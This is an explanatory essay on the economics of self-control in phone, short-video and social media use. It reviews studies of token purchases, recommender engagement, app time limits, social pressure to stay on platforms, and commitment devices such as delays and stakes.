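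Bao tested the model on an app that sells short dramas, which are like soap operas made for phones. The most popular drama has 80 one-minute episodes. The first nine are free, and viewers unlock the rest in order with nonrefundable tokens. The smallest pack of tokens costs $4.99 and covers seven or eight episodes, at 67 cents each. A $9.99 pack covers about 17 episodes, and a $19.99 pack covers about 37. The largest pack costs $29.99 and covers the whole series, at 37 cents an episode.

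A viewer who expects to finish the series should buy the largest pack, so Bao uses the size of a viewer's first pack to infer how much they planned to watch. In the April 2025 version of the paper, people who bought at least one pack intended to watch 28 minutes on average and watched 51, or 82% more. About 39% of them paid more than they needed to for the episodes they saw, and the average overpayment across all buyers was $5.51. One viewer bought the smallest pack repeatedly and finished the series in a single night.

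These data have a clear advantage over the studies of discounting among heavy phone users, which never compared people's plans with their behavior. Viewers also spent their own money, with no experimenter present. But nobody asked the viewers what they planned, and the sample is narrow. It covers 11,512 American viewers of one melodrama, more than three quarters of whom paid nothing, and 86% of the app's users are women.

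### Whether repeat purchases show a broken plan

A viewer who is unsure about the show also has a good reason to start with the smallest pack. The whole series costs $29.99, while starting small costs $4.99 now and another $29.99 later if the viewer decides to finish the show. Starting small is cheaper on average if the chance of giving up during the first pack is more than one in six. Of the people who bought the smallest pack between episodes 10 and 70, 30.7% stopped when it ran out. It may have been a sensible purchase for many of these buyers, even though the ones who carried on look in the data as if they had broken a plan. The comparison is also lopsided, because viewers who want more episodes than they first bought can buy more, while those who want fewer have already paid.

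Bao replies that viewers learn quickly whether they like the show. After the first episode, 92% go on to the next, rising to 97% after the second and about 99% from the third onwards. A third of people still buying tokens after episode 40 overpay, though they must know the show well by then. Uncertainty about the show's quality is therefore a weak explanation for late purchases, but uncertainty about other things, such as whether the viewer will have time to keep watching, could still explain them.

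Bao's September 2025 version of *Just One More Clip* adds a stricter check. For each stretch of the series, Bao calculates how much buyers of the smallest pack would have saved, on average, by buying a larger one and watching the same number of episodes. The average includes people who stopped soon afterwards and would have wasted money on a larger pack. If the average saving is positive, buying the smallest pack was a mistake overall, even allowing for its value as a way to try the show.

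| Episodes | Saving with $9.99 pack | Saving with $19.99 pack | Saving with $29.99 pack | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | −$1.72 | −$6.71 | −$10.05 | 797 |
| 20–30 | −$0.72 | −$4.75 | −$8.52 | 203 |
| 30–40 | −$0.84 | −$4.04 | −$8.70 | 140 |
| 40–50 | $0.20 | $1.75 | −$7.65 | 97 |
| 50–60 | $0.30 | −$2.05 | −$12.05 | 74 |
| 60–70 | $2.62 | −$6.16 | −$16.16 | 83 |
| 70–80 | −$3.28 | −$13.28 | −$23.28 | 154 |

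Seventeen of the 21 savings are negative. Some of these losses were almost inevitable, since a pack that covers 81 episodes is wasteful for someone who has 15 left. The $9.99 pack, which gives the fairest comparison, would have cost buyers more before episode 40 and saved them money between episodes 40 and 70.

Bao rightly argues that the negative figures are not evidence against self-control problems, because the check sets a lower bound on overpayment. It counts every sensible reason for buying a small pack and does not let viewers adjust their other purchases. But the negative figures don't support self-control problems either. Just over half of the purchases fall between episodes 10 and 20, and only 16% fall in the three stretches with any positive figure. Two of the four positive savings are 30 cents or less, and Bao gives no standard errors for them. The check therefore supports a self-control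 problem only among the fairly small group who were still buying the smallest pack late in the series. The 82% gap for all buyers probably reflects both broken plans and reasonable caution.

Even where viewers did break their plans, present bias may not be the cause. In the same version, Bao says that the data cannot distinguish present bias from inertia or from a habit that viewers fail to notice, because all three would produce the same purchases.

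The evidence on episode length is also indirect. In the May 2026 slides for *Just One More Clip*, Bao compares 353 dramas on the app. Each extra minute of episode length is associated with a completion rate about 2.4 percentage points lower, and the average rate is 11.4%. Without controls, the estimate is similar but not statistically significant. The main estimate compares dramas with the same number of episodes, so those with longer episodes are also longer overall. People may be less likely to finish a longer show.

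### How long the temptation lasts

Bao estimates how long temptation lasts from the mix of packs people bought. In the model, someone whose temptation reaches five minutes ahead expects to watch about five more episodes and buys the smallest pack, while someone whose temptation reaches fifteen minutes ahead buys the next size up. In the April 2025 version, temptation was worth 19 cents a minute and lasted 4.7 minutes on average. The duration varied widely and exceeded eight minutes for about a fifth of people. The average viewer's true value for an episode was about −1 cent, so temptation was much larger than the typical viewer's mild dislike of the show.

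The estimated duration of the temptation has changed a lot between versions. In September 2025 it was 6.6 minutes, while the temptation's strength was almost unchanged at 18.5 cents a minute. The duration rose to 11.2 minutes in the latest abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted as *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026). The 82% gap between intended and actual viewing stayed the same because it comes directly from the purchase records, whereas the duration depends on the rest of the model. The April version capped the duration at 30 minutes and the September 2025 version at 60. By May 2026 Bao had also let viewers in the model learn gradually how much they liked the show.

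The April model did not match the pattern of purchases closely either. For episodes 41 to 60, it predicted that 30% of the remaining viewers would buy the smallest pack and 1% would buy the $19.99 pack, but the actual figures were 12% and 21%. The duration estimate depends on these proportions, so no single estimate is very reliable. All the estimates suggest that the temptation lasts minutes rather than hours, but a temptation lasting hours would be hard to detect in an 80-minute series.

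The uncertainty matters little for the basic argument, because every estimate of how long temptation lasts is well above the one minute that an episode lasts. It matters more for remedies, because in the model a five-minute break stops most people if temptation typically lasts three minutes, but far fewer if it lasts eleven.

### Simulated changes to the app

Bao also used the model to simulate changes to the app. The table gives the revised results from the May 2026 slides. User surplus is what the drama is worth to viewers, minus what they pay. It includes the extra enjoyment from habit formation but leaves out temptation.

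| Change | User surplus per viewer | Platform profit per viewer | Viewers who buy tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.25 | $5.32 | 23% |
| No $4.99 pack | $0.21 | $4.01 | 14% |
| No $4.99 or $9.99 pack | $0.32 | $3.64 | 12% |
| Default time limit, 10 cents to switch off | −$0.16 | $4.54 | 20% |
| Default time limit, 50 cents to switch off | $0.06 | $3.87 | 18% |
| One-minute break before buying | −$0.20 | $5.09 | 22% |
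| Five-minute break before buying | −$0.07 | $4.61 | 20% |

Removing small token packs helps viewers more than a limit or a break does. Someone who expects to watch for a few more minutes may pay $4.99 but not $9.99. The share of viewers who finish the series stays at about 10%, and those who still buy tokens spend more. The benefit therefore comes mainly from people who never start paying, rather than from people who stop sooner.

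The time limit works because naive users underestimate how long they will watch. Switching it off could take money or just effort. A user who expects to stop in five minutes sees no reason to spend even a little of either to remove a twelve-minute limit, so they leave it on. Users whose temptation lasts longer than the limit switch it off.

In every simulation, the platform loses more from these changes than viewers gain. A viewer who pays $5 for episodes worth $4 to them would be $1 better off not buying them, while the app would lose the whole $5. An app that earns money this way has little reason to make the changes voluntarily.

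The size of the problem depends on the version. With no changes to the app, the average viewer came out 33 cents ahead in the April 2025 version and 21 cents ahead in the September 2025 version, but 25 cents behind in the May 2026 version. In the April 2025 version, making the paid episodes seven minutes long instead of one reduced the average loss from temptation modestly, from 45 cents to 37. Bao has not tested any of the changes on real viewers and calls for a field experiment.

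Bao also applies the estimates to TikTok and calculates a loss to American users of $10.2 billion a month. The calculation assumes that 150 million people watching free, unconnected videos have the same tastes and temptations as the viewers of one melodrama. The 2026 slides call this extrapolation a "fun exercise", and it uses no data on what TikTok users planned or preferred.

### Why a recommender learns from impulsive choices

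In Bao's model the app offers everyone the same videos, but TikTok and similar platforms choose each video with a recommender, software that uses what has held a user's attention before to predict what will hold it next. Suppose one clip has a true value of +1 and no temptation, and another has a true value of −1 and a temptation of 3. At the moment of choosing, they seem to be worth +1 and +2, so the user picks the second. Clicks and viewing time reflect only the sum of true value and temptation, so a recommender trained on them offers more clips like the second.

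Researchers who use viewing records also have trouble telling videos people were glad to have seen from videos they couldn't stop watching. In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of habit formation to two large sets of short-video viewing records. They found that watching videos makes people want to watch more at first but later tires them out. However, they measured a video's value to a user by how likely the user was to click on it and how much of it they watched, so both kinds of video would get the same score.

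Xu and colleagues report that viewing keeps becoming more rewarding for an average of 6.7 minutes in one set of records and 4.9 in the other before people tire of it. They call this the "duration of addiction". The figures are similar to Bao's early estimates of χ, but χ is how far ahead the temptation reaches. In simulations with artificial users, more varied recommendations weakened the addictive pattern.

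In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only their engagement, such as clicks and time spent. In their model, each user has two ways of deciding. "System 2" is deliberate, and the researchers treat its preferences as the user's real ones. "System 1" is impulsive and can keep the user watching after system 2 would have stopped.

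A simplified example shows why engagement can be a misleading measure for such a platform. Suppose a session begins with ten worthwhile videos, each worth 2 more to the user than doing something else. Every video after that is worth 1 less than doing something else. If system 2 were in control, the user would leave after the tenth video, but each time there is a probability p that system 1 leads the user to watch another. The average number of extra videos is p/(1 − p).

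| Feed | Worthwhile videos | p | Extra videos | Total watched | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| Harder to put down | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| More worthwhile | 18 | 0.5 | 1 | 19 | 35 |

The platform can raise engagement from 11 videos to 19 by making the feed harder to put down or by making it better. The first change lowers the session's value to the user by 8 and the second raises it by 16, but the platform measures the same increase in engagement either way. If p rises to 0.96, the user watches 34 videos and the session's value falls to −4. Each increase in p would look like an improvement to the platform until the user foresaw this loss and stopped opening the app, at which point engagement would suddenly fall to zero.

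More engagement can therefore help or harm users, depending on which feature of the content produced it. To find out which, a platform needs another source of information, such as asking people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that many people say they spend more time on social media than they want to, which a platform could not learn from viewing time alone.

### How much foresight users need to train their feed

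Users could also try to correct the recommender by refusing to open the videos that tempt them. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead they would have to look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, which builds on that of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, system 2 decides whether to open an item and system 1 decides how long to stay.

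One of Shirali's examples is a person who puts on calm music while working and leaves autoplay on. The service can continue with calm music or switch to a favourite singer, who is distracting but keeps the person listening for longer. If the service selects music to increase listening time, it will switch to the singer.

Suppose a tempting video is worth 8 to the user and holds them for ten minutes, while a better one is worth 10 and holds them for five. A recommender that maximises viewing time offers the tempting video for as long as the user keeps opening it. The user can get it to offer the better video only by opening the tempting one less than half the time, which brings the tempting video's average viewing time below five minutes.

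This is hardest when many other users prefer the tempting videos, because the recommender then initially predicts that this user does too. The user can best correct that prediction by refusing the tempting video outright. Refusing loses them 8 now and gains them 2 on every video afterwards. If γ is the weight they give to each video relative to the one before it, accepting every tempting video is worth 8/(1 − γ), and refusing once is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ is above 0.8.

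Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many videos ahead the user considers. It has to be greater than r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)), where r(a) is the value of the tempting video and r(b) is the value of the better one. In this example, the threshold is 10/2, or five videos. If the tempting video were worth 9.5, the user would have to look more than 20 videos ahead. Users with shorter horizons keep watching what the recommender favors.

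A button for rejecting videos can make this easier, even if pressing it takes some effort and brings no direct reward. The user can press it to show the recommender what they want and still watch some of the tempting videos in the meantime. If the effort of pressing it is set at 0.5, the horizon the user needs in this example falls from 5 videos to 3.25.

These results are purely theoretical. Shirali assumes that users know what each video is worth to them and discount exponentially, and that the recommender interprets their refusals correctly. Present bias would make refusing videos harder, because the sacrifice is immediate and the better recommendations come later. If everything after the current video counted only three quarters as much, the horizon needed would rise from 5 videos to about 6.3. A naive user with a horizon between those two figures would always plan to start refusing at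 the next video but never do so.

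## How much social media use comes from self-control problems

The third premise of the argument about phones is that preference reversals explain a good part of the use people would rather have avoided. Testing this premise requires estimating how many minutes of use they explain. The most detailed estimate comes from a 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, who attribute 31% of the time people spent on six popular apps to self-control problems. About half of that figure comes directly from how much people cut back when they could set themselves limits, and the rest comes from a model of habit.

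### What each explanation of heavy use predicts

Some people may spend hours on social media simply because they enjoy it. They would cut back if someone paid them to, but would return to their old use when the payments stopped. They would not want a time limit.

Habit formation means that use today raises the desire for use tomorrow. If people with a habit are paid to cut back for a while, they will therefore still use the apps less after the payments stop. Someone may get more out of a forum as they come to know its members, so a habit is not necessarily a mistake. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a theory of "rational addiction", in which people foresee their habits and take them into account when deciding how much to use a product today. If rational addicts learn in May that someone will pay them to use their phones less in June, they start cutting back in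 May, because a weaker habit will make it easier to cut back in June.

Gruber and Kőszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, tested whether American smokers respond to cigarette tax increases before the increases take effect. They used birth records to measure how much new mothers smoked between the date a state passed an increase and the date it took effect. Smoking fell after a state announced an increase, so smokers do not ignore the future altogether. But the theory of rational addiction predicts this drop with or without β–δ discounting, and the data could not distinguish the two versions.

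The two versions imply very different taxes. A rational addict has already weighed the harm to their own health, so a tax only needs to reflect the harm to others. If smokers have present bias, the tax should also reflect the harm they do to themselves, which Gruber and Kőszegi put at about $30 a pack, 100 times the harm to others. *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) adds that present bias tends to make people consume too much of an addictive product, and that knowing about the bias can reduce or increase this overconsumption.

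Cutting back early therefore shows that people pay attention to their habits, but it does not show whether they have self-control problems. Wanting to limit one's own future use is better evidence of such problems, because a rational addict would not need a limit.

People may also know that they are forming a habit but choose as if they were not. This is a form of projection bias, the tendency to act as though one's future desires will match today's. Finally, people may use a platform mainly because others are on it and they fear being left out.

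| Explanation | Cuts back before a payment starts | Uses less after it ends | Wants limits on own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | No | No | No |
| Foreseen habit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Habit with present bias | Yes | Yes | Yes, if aware of the bias |
| Habit with projection bias | Little or not at all | Yes | No |
| Fear of being left out | No | No | No, but may want everyone to leave |

Several of these can be true of the same person.

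### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott and colleagues recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phone use. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an app built for the study that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The analysis covers the 1,933 people who stayed until the end. On average they spent 153 minutes a day on the six apps studied: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers often call this social media use, although it includes everything people did in a browser.

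The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of these apps over three weeks, up to $150. This works out at $2.50 for each hour given up. Participants learned about the payment three weeks before it began, so the researchers could see whether they cut back early.

While the payment was available, people offered it used the apps for 56 minutes a day (39%) less than people who were not. Much of their usual time on the apps was therefore worth less than $2.50 an hour to them. They used the apps for 19 minutes a day less in the first three weeks after the payment ended, and 12 minutes less in the next three. Habit formation would explain this lasting effect, but enjoyment alone would not.

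Before the payment began, use fell by only 5 minutes a day, and most of that drop came soon after the announcement. Someone weakening a habit in preparation would cut back most just before the payment started. In the second half of the waiting period, the reduction was about 2 minutes a day. The model predicts a reduction of 16 minutes for people who take full account of their habits.

Participants predicted that the payment would reduce their use by 52 minutes a day, close to the actual figure, and that some of the reduction would last. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people understood habit formation but mostly ignored it when deciding how much to use their phones. Ordinary present bias is unlikely to explain such a weak response. If people gave future benefits three quarters of their full weight, the early reduction should have been about 12 minutes, well above what the researchers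 observed.

### When people start cutting back early

Two smaller trials with university students found a clearer early response. Somasundaram, Zimmermann and Pham (2022), in *Future incentives to reduce mobile phone usage*, ran the first with 110 students, some of whom had no target or payment. One group learned nine days in advance that, during a ten-day period, they could earn €2 for each day they used their phones at least 25% less than before. These students reduced their use before they could earn anything, and the heaviest users accounted for most of the reduction. The effect did not last after the payments ended, but by then the pandemic had closed the university and many students had dropped out. In a second trial, with a 30% target and 14 days of payments, students again cut back early, and their use stayed lower after the payments ended.

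Somasundaram and colleagues take this as evidence of rational addiction. They also found that students who were more confident of meeting the later target met it more often before the payments began. But students who find it easy to put their phones down would be both more confident and more successful, whether or not they thought about habit.

The design may also explain why these students responded more than the Americans did. The students had a specific daily target from the start, and some people begin working towards a target as soon as they have one. Allcott and colleagues, by contrast, offered money for any reduction below a benchmark and sent text messages stressing that using the phone less before the payment period earned no bonus. The students' early response may therefore have come partly from having a goal. Even if it came entirely from anticipating habit formation, it would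 be equally consistent with present bias, given Gruber and Kőszegi's result.

*Excessive Dependence on Mobile Social Apps* (Kwon, So and colleagues, 2016) followed the weekly app use of thousands of smartphone users for 13 months to test for rational addiction. Somasundaram and colleagues count the study as support for the theory, but ran their own trials because observational data like these give little clear evidence about causes.

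### What people did when they could set limits

To measure self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues let 60% of their participants set daily time limits for the apps on their phones. They chose this group independently of the payment group. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, the app closed, and most people could not reopen it immediately. The length of the delay varied at random between participants.

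Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 89% at some point set one tight enough that it would have reduced their earlier use. In the last three weeks of the study, 78% still had such a limit. Over 12 weeks, access to limits reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The reduction was still 19 minutes a day in the final week, so novelty probably explains little of it.

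Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. About 58% would give up some money, and 20% would give up more than $10. Demand for commitment can be hard to interpret, but participants who valued the limits more also tended to set tighter ones and to say they wanted to use their phones less.

The limits reduced total screen time by less. Participants spent about 12 of the 22 minutes they saved on other apps on the same phone, and they reported spending about 4 more minutes on the six apps on other devices. The payment caused no detectable shift to other apps. The limits may therefore have led some people to replace one way of passing the time with another, which helps them only if they prefer the replacement.

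The researchers also asked participants in a survey how much time they wanted to spend on each app, then encouraged them to set limits to match. Allcott and colleagues say in their June 2026 brief that the limits would probably have had a smaller effect without this guidance. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much people will cut back with help than of how many would install a blocker unprompted. Some participants may also have set limits partly because the researchers encouraged them to.

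People without limits or payments underestimated their future use by an average of 6.1 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use and offered a reward for an accurate prediction. In the model, this means they foresaw about three quarters of the temptation they would face. They were more aware of their own weakness than the participants in Fedyk's experiment, perhaps because most of them had used these apps for years, while Fedyk's participants were making predictions about an unfamiliar task.

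### How the model gets from 22 minutes to 48

Limits show how much people cut back over a few weeks. To estimate what would happen if self-control problems disappeared for good, Allcott and colleagues built a model in which use also feeds a habit. Let x(t) be the hours a day that a person spends on the apps in a three-week period t, and let s(t) be their habit stock, a measure of past use. Then

s(t+1) = ρ(s(t) + x(t)),

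where ρ (rho) is the share of past use that carries over into the next period. At a ρ of 0.3, an extra hour a day in one period adds 0.3 to the habit stock in the next and 0.09 in the one after.

The value of spending x hours on the apps, judged in advance, is

(ξ − p)x + ζsx + (η/2)x².

Here ξ (xi) is how much the person values the first moments of use, p is the price of an hour, and ζ (zeta) is how strongly habit raises the value of use. The number η (eta) is negative, so each extra hour is worth less than the one before. The full model also lets the habit stock affect well-being directly, but a person who ignores habit when choosing disregards this effect.

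In the moment, the person acts as if each hour of use were worth an extra γ (gamma). This extra value represents temptation, which is absent when the person judges the same use in advance.

A person who ignores habit when choosing keeps using the apps until another moment seems to be worth nothing:

ξ − p + γ + ζs + ηx = 0.

If their use is steady from one period to the next, the habit stock is steady too, at s = ρx/(1 − ρ). Substituting this into the equation gives

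x = (ξ − p + γ)/(−η − ζρ/(1 − ρ)).

Habit appears only in the denominator. A stronger habit makes the denominator smaller, so each dollar of temptation adds more to steady use.

The researchers could calculate the main quantities directly from the experiment.

| Quantity | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| η, how fast use loses value | $2.50 an hour reduced use by 55.9 minutes a day | −2.68 |
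| γ, temptation | Limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks | $1.09 an hour |
| ρ, habit carried over | How fast the payment's effect faded | 0.30 |
| ζ, effect of habit on value | How much of the payment's effect remained after it ended | 3.08 |

The temptation estimate uses the effect of limits in the first three weeks (24.3 minutes) instead of the 12-week average (22 minutes). Without habit, a temptation of $1.09 adds 1.09/2.68 hours to daily use, or about 24 minutes. With habit, the denominator falls from 2.68 to about 1.37, and the same temptation adds 0.80 hours, or 48 minutes. That is 31% of the 153 minutes that participants spent on the apps at the start.

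Habit formation roughly doubles the effect. In a steady state, each minute of use creates enough desire for another 0.49 minutes, which in turn create enough for another 0.24, and so on, for a total of almost two minutes.

With these estimates, the model predicts that the effect of the limits should have grown as people lost their habit, from 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks to about 33, 38 and 41 in the next three periods. In the experiment, it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. If motivation faded, the 31% could still be right, but if limits don't weaken a habit the way payments do, it is too high. The estimate of ρ is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.49.

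Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. In the model, the limits remove all temptation, but people often extended them. If everyone had kept to the limits they set, total phone use would have fallen by 53 minutes a day from its earlier level. Most of the researchers' alternative calculations give a larger effect than 31%, as does weighting the sample to better match the American population.

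Participants' own answers fall between the two figures. At the start, 42% said they used their phones the right amount and almost nobody said too little. The rest wanted to use them 34% less on average. Across the whole sample, the average desired reduction was about a fifth, although the question covered all phone use, not just the six apps. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that self-control problems account for at least about a sixth of these participants' use. The 31% figure is a reasonable estimate of the long-run effect, but it relies on a pattern of habit that did not appear among the people with limits.

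None of these figures estimates hyperbolic discounting. The model assumes that the product is tempting and measures how tempting it is, but does not measure how value falls with delay. In the β–δ model, temptation is (1 − β) times the later harm from an hour of use. A temptation of $1.09 is consistent with a β of 0.75 and a later harm of $4.36, or with a β of 0.6 and a later harm of about $2.73. The experiment cannot distinguish between these combinations or rule out a temptation unrelated to delay.

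The strength of temptation also seems to depend heavily on the product. Bao's estimate for viewers of a short drama was about $11 an hour, ten times as high. The two models define temptation differently and infer it from different behavior, so the comparison is rough, but it is still a good reason not to apply the 31% to every app.

### Who overuses social media and what it costs them

People vary widely around the average of 48 minutes. According to the June 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A uniform limit strict enough to help the heaviest overusers would therefore restrict many people who have little to gain from it.

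The estimated cost to each person is small. In the model, the cost of excess use ranges from almost nothing to $1.09 an hour, and averages about 55 cents an hour. At 24 minutes a day, that is 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that participants would give up for the limits. Across 254 million American users, the loss is about $20.3 billion a year. This estimate does not include the extra use that comes from habit, or any direct effect of past use on people's well-being, which the experiment could not measure.

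Allcott and colleagues compare this with estimates that individual platforms give American users $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. People can use social media more than they would like and still be much better off with it than without it.

The effects on well-being were also small. The payment raised an overall index by 0.09 standard deviations, which is 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy, according to the brief. Limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Both reduced reports of losing sleep to the phone or using it for longer than intended,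 although people who have just set themselves limits may be inclined to report that they worked. The surveys covered at most six weeks of reduced use, which may be too short for larger benefits to appear.

The 2020 estimates may not describe social media use today. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, when people were using their phones more, although its effects stayed fairly stable as conditions changed. Short videos have since become much more common, and Bao's model gives some reason to think they make overuse worse. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34. Results were similar for those under 30, but none were under 18. Allcott and colleagues suspect that teenagers have more severe self-control problems, but note that they may also get more out of social media.

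### Pressure to use a platform because others do

Most estimates of consumer surplus assume that everyone else keeps using the platform. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) show that the surplus can turn negative without this assumption. They asked more than 1,000 American college students about giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, in choices that could lead to real payments. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), reports the average results for users.

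| Choice | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if other participants are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants on campus to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

The average user is $24 worse off using TikTok alongside everyone else on campus than they would be if no one there used it. Being the only one to quit would make them another $55 worse off, for a total of $79, so they keep using it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

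Users' preferences varied a lot around these averages. When money was at stake, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred the platform to disappear from campus. When the researchers simply asked whether users would rather live in a world without it, the figures were 33% and 57%. TikTok therefore looks like the bigger trap on the first measure, but Instagram does on the second. The choice about the whole campus was also less realistic than the choice about leaving alone. Bursztyn and colleagues say in the 2023 version of their paper that a campus-wide shutdown would go ahead only if they recruited two thirds of the students, and participants thought this had about a 45% chance for Instagram. But students who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubt about the shutdown probably doesn't explain the result. College students may also feel more social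 pressure than other adults.

People can be caught in this kind of trap without having a self-control problem. A student can wish at noon and at eleven at night that nobody used Instagram, and still want to use it at both times because their friends do. A limit on the student's own phone would make them miss out without changing what their friends do. But a limit can help someone who breaks their own plans, even if nobody else changes.

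The two problems can make each other worse. One person's late-night posts give their friends a reason to check their phones, which strengthens the friends' habits. The 31% figure does not include this effect, because the model treats each person's use separately. If a group of friends set limits together, their use could fall by more than the experiment suggests.

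## What counts as a commitment device, and why a delay can work

The time limits that Allcott and colleagues tested are a recent version of an old idea. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he asks to be let go. When he hears the song and begs for release, they tie him tighter.

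Schelling, in *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, describes a person who, if they could settle a matter in advance, would choose something other than what they know they will choose when the time comes. This foresight matters because it gives the person a reason to bind themselves. Ulysses has himself tied up because he expects to give in to the Sirens, while a fully naive person would not expect to give in and so would sail past without ropes.

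### What makes something a commitment device

*Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines a commitment device as an arrangement that restricts a person's future choices by making some of them more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive". Its main purpose must be to help the person carry out a plan they might otherwise break, and it must not be a strategic move against anyone else. Buying a concert ticket in advance doesn't usually qualify, because the buyer only wants to be sure of a seat. An opera pass can qualify if the buyer wants to become more cultured, but not if the aim is to keep a husband away from a football game.

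The same purchase can therefore be a commitment device for one person and not for another. Bryan and colleagues give the example of people who buy junk food in small packages to avoid eating too much. This works only if getting the next package takes some effort, and getting another small token pack in Bao's drama app did not.

Since motives are hard to observe, economists look for people who accept a restriction that brings them no other benefit. Schilbach describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues with data-entry workers in India. The workers could set a daily target. They got normal pay for each item if they reached it and half pay if they fell short. They could never earn more with a target than under the ordinary contract for the same work, but they chose one 36% of the time. Allcott and colleagues paid people to use their phones less, but those payments fail this test because participants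 had an obvious reason to want the money.

Commitment devices range from hard to soft, depending on how much a person loses by breaking them. The table applies the definition to some common phone arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it changes | Hard or soft | Commitment device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site blocker with no override | Options | Hard while the block lasts | Yes |
| Money staked on a goal | Price | Hard if the sum is large | Yes |
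| Physical tag that unlocks apps | Effort and timing | Soft if the tag is in the next room, hard if it is at the office | Yes |
| Deleting an app | Effort and timing | Soft | Yes, if the aim is to use it less |
| Greyscale screen | Appeal of the apps | Soft | Yes, but a weak one |
| Reminder | Information | Neither | No |
| Activity tracker | Information | Neither | No, unless other people see the record |

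Deleting an app creates a short delay rather than removing the option to use it, because the account still exists and reinstalling the app takes a minute or two. Someone who deletes the app to free up storage has made no commitment, even if they end up using it less.

A greyscale screen is harder to classify, because every app still opens at once and without penalty. But it makes the temptation less pleasant, much like a nail-biting treatment that Bryan and colleagues count as a commitment device. An ordinary reminder doesn't qualify, because it changes neither the options nor the penalty for choosing them. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2019) lists one tool that keeps the phone vibrating until the user closes the app. That annoyance is a small penalty, so the reminder starts to qualify. A tracker can also qualify if friends see the results, since overuse then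 causes the user some embarrassment.

Staked money has to be worth more to the user than the session it is meant to prevent. In the earlier β–δ example (pleasure 10, later harm 15, β 0.6), the late-night session is worth +1 to the user that night, so an immediate loss of anything over 1 would stop them. If they pay the next day, the loss must be above 1.67, because present bias discounts the penalty as it does the later harm. A stake that is too small leaves the user worse off than having no stake. Bryan and colleagues imagine a runner who promises a friend $1,000 if she walks any of a ten-mile run. If that isn't enough to keep her running, she walks and loses the money too.

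### Why a delay can be enough

Suppose the same user has set a time limit that they can lift by pressing a button. If the app opens at once, the session is worth +1, so they press the button. If the app opens only after the temptation has passed, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future when the user decides whether to press. The session is then worth −3, just as it was when they planned the evening, so they leave the limit in place even though they could lift it without penalty.

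A delay works only if it is longer than the period the user treats as "now". If that period is ten minutes and the delay is two, the session is still tempting and the user presses the button. Bao's estimates of this period for one short drama ranged from about 5 to 11 minutes, but nobody knows whether they apply to other apps.

Hyperbolic discounting has no sharp boundary between the present and the future, and the necessary delay can be much longer. In the bedtime example, the rested morning is worth 7.1 at 11 pm. Scrolling after a wait of d hours is worth 10/(1 + 0.2d), which falls below 7.1 only when the wait is longer than two hours. The numbers are invented, but they show that two models with the same preference reversal can imply very different delays.

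Once the wait ends, the session is worth +1 again, because a user who pressed the button at 11:00 can scroll immediately at 11:15. A sophisticated user foresees this and doesn't press, but a naive user expects to resist at 11:15 and may press just in case, since it seems harmless. For the naive user, the delay prevents the session only if the craving fades during the wait or if pressing the button takes enough effort to put them off.

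In *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, Schelling (1984) recommends delays because cravings can fade and "the crisis may pass before the time is up". He also suggests combining a delay with a penalty. A smoker could promise to pay $100 to a political candidate they despise for every cigarette they don't announce 24 hours in advance. Schelling would let the smoker withdraw the notice at any time, so a decision not to smoke takes effect immediately, but a decision to smoke must last a full day to avoid the penalty.

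A pause of a few seconds is too short to outlast the temptation in any of Bao's estimates, but it can still deter use as a minor nuisance. If later harm is h, the session is worth 10 − 0.6h to the user in the moment. That is +3.4 for a harm of 11 and only +0.4 for a harm of 16, so a minor nuisance will stop the second session but not the first. Among equally pleasurable sessions, a little friction stops the most harmful ones first, because the user was already close to declining them.

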